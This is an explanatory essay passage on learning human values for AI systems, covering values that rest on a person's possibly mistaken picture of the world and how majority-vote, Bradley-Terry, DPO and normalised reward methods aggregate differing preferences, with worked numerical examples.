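People value things they infer from what they see and hear, such as trees, friends and happiness, rather than photons or the positions of atoms. In Wentworth's model, a person chooses the action with the highest average value of u(Z), where Z stands for these inferred things, called latent variables. She wants u(Z) itself to be high, not just her estimate of it, because she wants other people to be happy and not merely to look happy. But Z belongs to her own picture of the world, and parts of that picture may not match anything real. If she values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, there is no fact about how well a world satisfies that value.

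An AI system may have to help a person whose picture of the world is partly wrong. If it uses her picture, it will make bad predictions wherever that picture is wrong. If it uses a more accurate one, the things she cares about may not appear in it. Asking her to rate actions instead of worlds doesn't avoid the difficulty, because she still has to judge the actions' effects in her own terms. Someone from the Middle Ages, for example, could hardly give a useful rating to a proposal for genetic engineering.

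The problem is less serious for many everyday concepts. As Wentworth points out, even an alien with very different ideas could notice that trees form a recurring pattern, since examining one reveals something about others. People's concept of happiness probably refers to something real in other people. It is less clear what the concept refers to in people running on computers, whom Tyre said he wouldn't mind if they were happy. A labeller could know every detail of how those computers worked and still find that her concept of happiness didn't determine whether it applied to them.

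Rating descriptions of outcomes is more manageable, but descriptions omit many details. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) treats an outcome as a set of fully detailed possible worlds. The outcome "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" contains every world where the tower is in Rome, whatever else is true there. A labeller who gives this outcome 7 out of 10 probably has in mind a world much like ours with the tower moved. The score is little help in judging a world where the tower is in Rome and Paris has burned down, but a planner could still choose that world.

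One answer to the problem of ghosts is to ask what the person would care about if she learned that ghosts don't exist. She might value the memory of the dead instead, or drop the concern. But this answer relies on her idealised judgement again, and what she ends up caring about might depend on how she is told.

### When people want different things

Even if each person's ratings were perfectly clear, a policy that serves many people needs some way to combine them. Suppose a company has to decide whether its chatbot should include jokes in its answers (option A) or leave them out (option B). Out of every 100 users, 60 slightly prefer A, scoring it 6 out of 10 and B 5. The other 40 strongly prefer B, scoring it 9 and A only 2. A majority vote favours A, but the average scores are

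A: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4

B: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6

so B is better on average. Both results follow from the same flawless judgements, and nobody is mistaken about anything.

A developer can't tell from comparisons which situation they are in. If people always choose what they prefer, 60% will choose A. That would still be true if the 40 users preferred B by only a single point, though A would then have the higher average. Collecting more comparisons only measures the 60% more precisely.

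People's choices are usually less consistent than that, and someone with a weak preference is more likely to pick the other option by chance. In the example, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that about 44% would choose A, which happens to favour the option with the higher average, but the formula doesn't always do so. If everyone prefers A by 0.4 points, it predicts that 60% of choices will go to A. It predicts the same if 65% of people prefer A by 2.5 points and 35% prefer B by 10, although B is then much better on average.

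Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the problem is general. If there are at least two types of user and at least two options, no amount of anonymous comparison data is enough to learn how the options rank by average reward. The result holds for any model in which the chance of choosing an option varies continuously with the difference in reward. Ariel Procaccia, a co-author, and two other researchers had earlier proved it for the Bradley-Terry model.

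Shirali and colleagues also show that, with enough data, direct preference optimisation on anonymous comparisons ranks answers by a version of the Borda count, which is the chance that a random person prefers an answer to a random alternative from the dataset. This ranking can favour answers nobody much likes. In their example, one type of user strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But the medium summary ranks first, because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with the others, while a short or long one wins 49.8%.

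The ranking also depends on which alternatives happen to be in the dataset. In another example with three answers, raising the third answer's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences.

Direct human reward records how strongly people feel, so it could solve this if people used the scale in the same way. A random user would score each episode, and the policy would learn to leave out the jokes. But the psychiatrists used their scale differently even with a shared rubric, and people who knew how the company used the scores might exaggerate. If everyone gave 10 to their favourite and 0 to the other option, A would average 6 and B 4, and the majority would win again.

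Ordinary technical choices can have the same effect. DeepSeek's method calculates advantages by subtracting the mean score for each question and dividing by the standard deviation. If one person scores both options, this turns 6 and 5 into +1 and −1, and 2 and 9 into −1 and +1. Strong and weak preferences then count equally, and A wins by an average of 0.2 to −0.2. This corrects for labellers who use only part of the scale, but it applies the same adjustment to labellers who care less.

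Keeping track of who gave which label helps to some extent. Shirali and colleagues found that pairing each comparison with another from the same person makes it possible to correct part of the error. With feedback from every type of user on every example, training can in principle find the policy that is best on average. Removing the reward model makes this harder, because any method guaranteed to find that policy can then use only the examples on which all types agree, and must discard most of the data when people disagree a lot. The researchers conclude that an efficient method would need a separate reward model for each type of user.

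None of this shows that the average is the right thing to maximise. Shirali and colleagues do prove that, under weak assumptions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. A rule that chooses the option whose worst-off users do best, for example, doesn't meet this condition. In the chatbot example it chooses B, whose lowest score is 5, over A, whose lowest is 2. Subtracting 4 from both of the first group's scores would change none of their comparisons, but the lowest scores would then be 2 for A and 1 for B, so the rule would choose A. This is a good reason not to apply such a rule to comparison data, but it isn't a moral argument against caring most about the worst-off, because a developer could collect other information about how well off people are.

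Someone therefore has to decide whether to count people equally, weigh the strength of their preferences or protect those with most to lose. People who believe that value is independent of human judgement will think one of these rules may be correct, while ideal observers might not agree on one. If those affected are entitled to decide, they should presumably choose the rule too, but they would need some rule to make that choice. In practice, the developer usually decides by choosing a training method.
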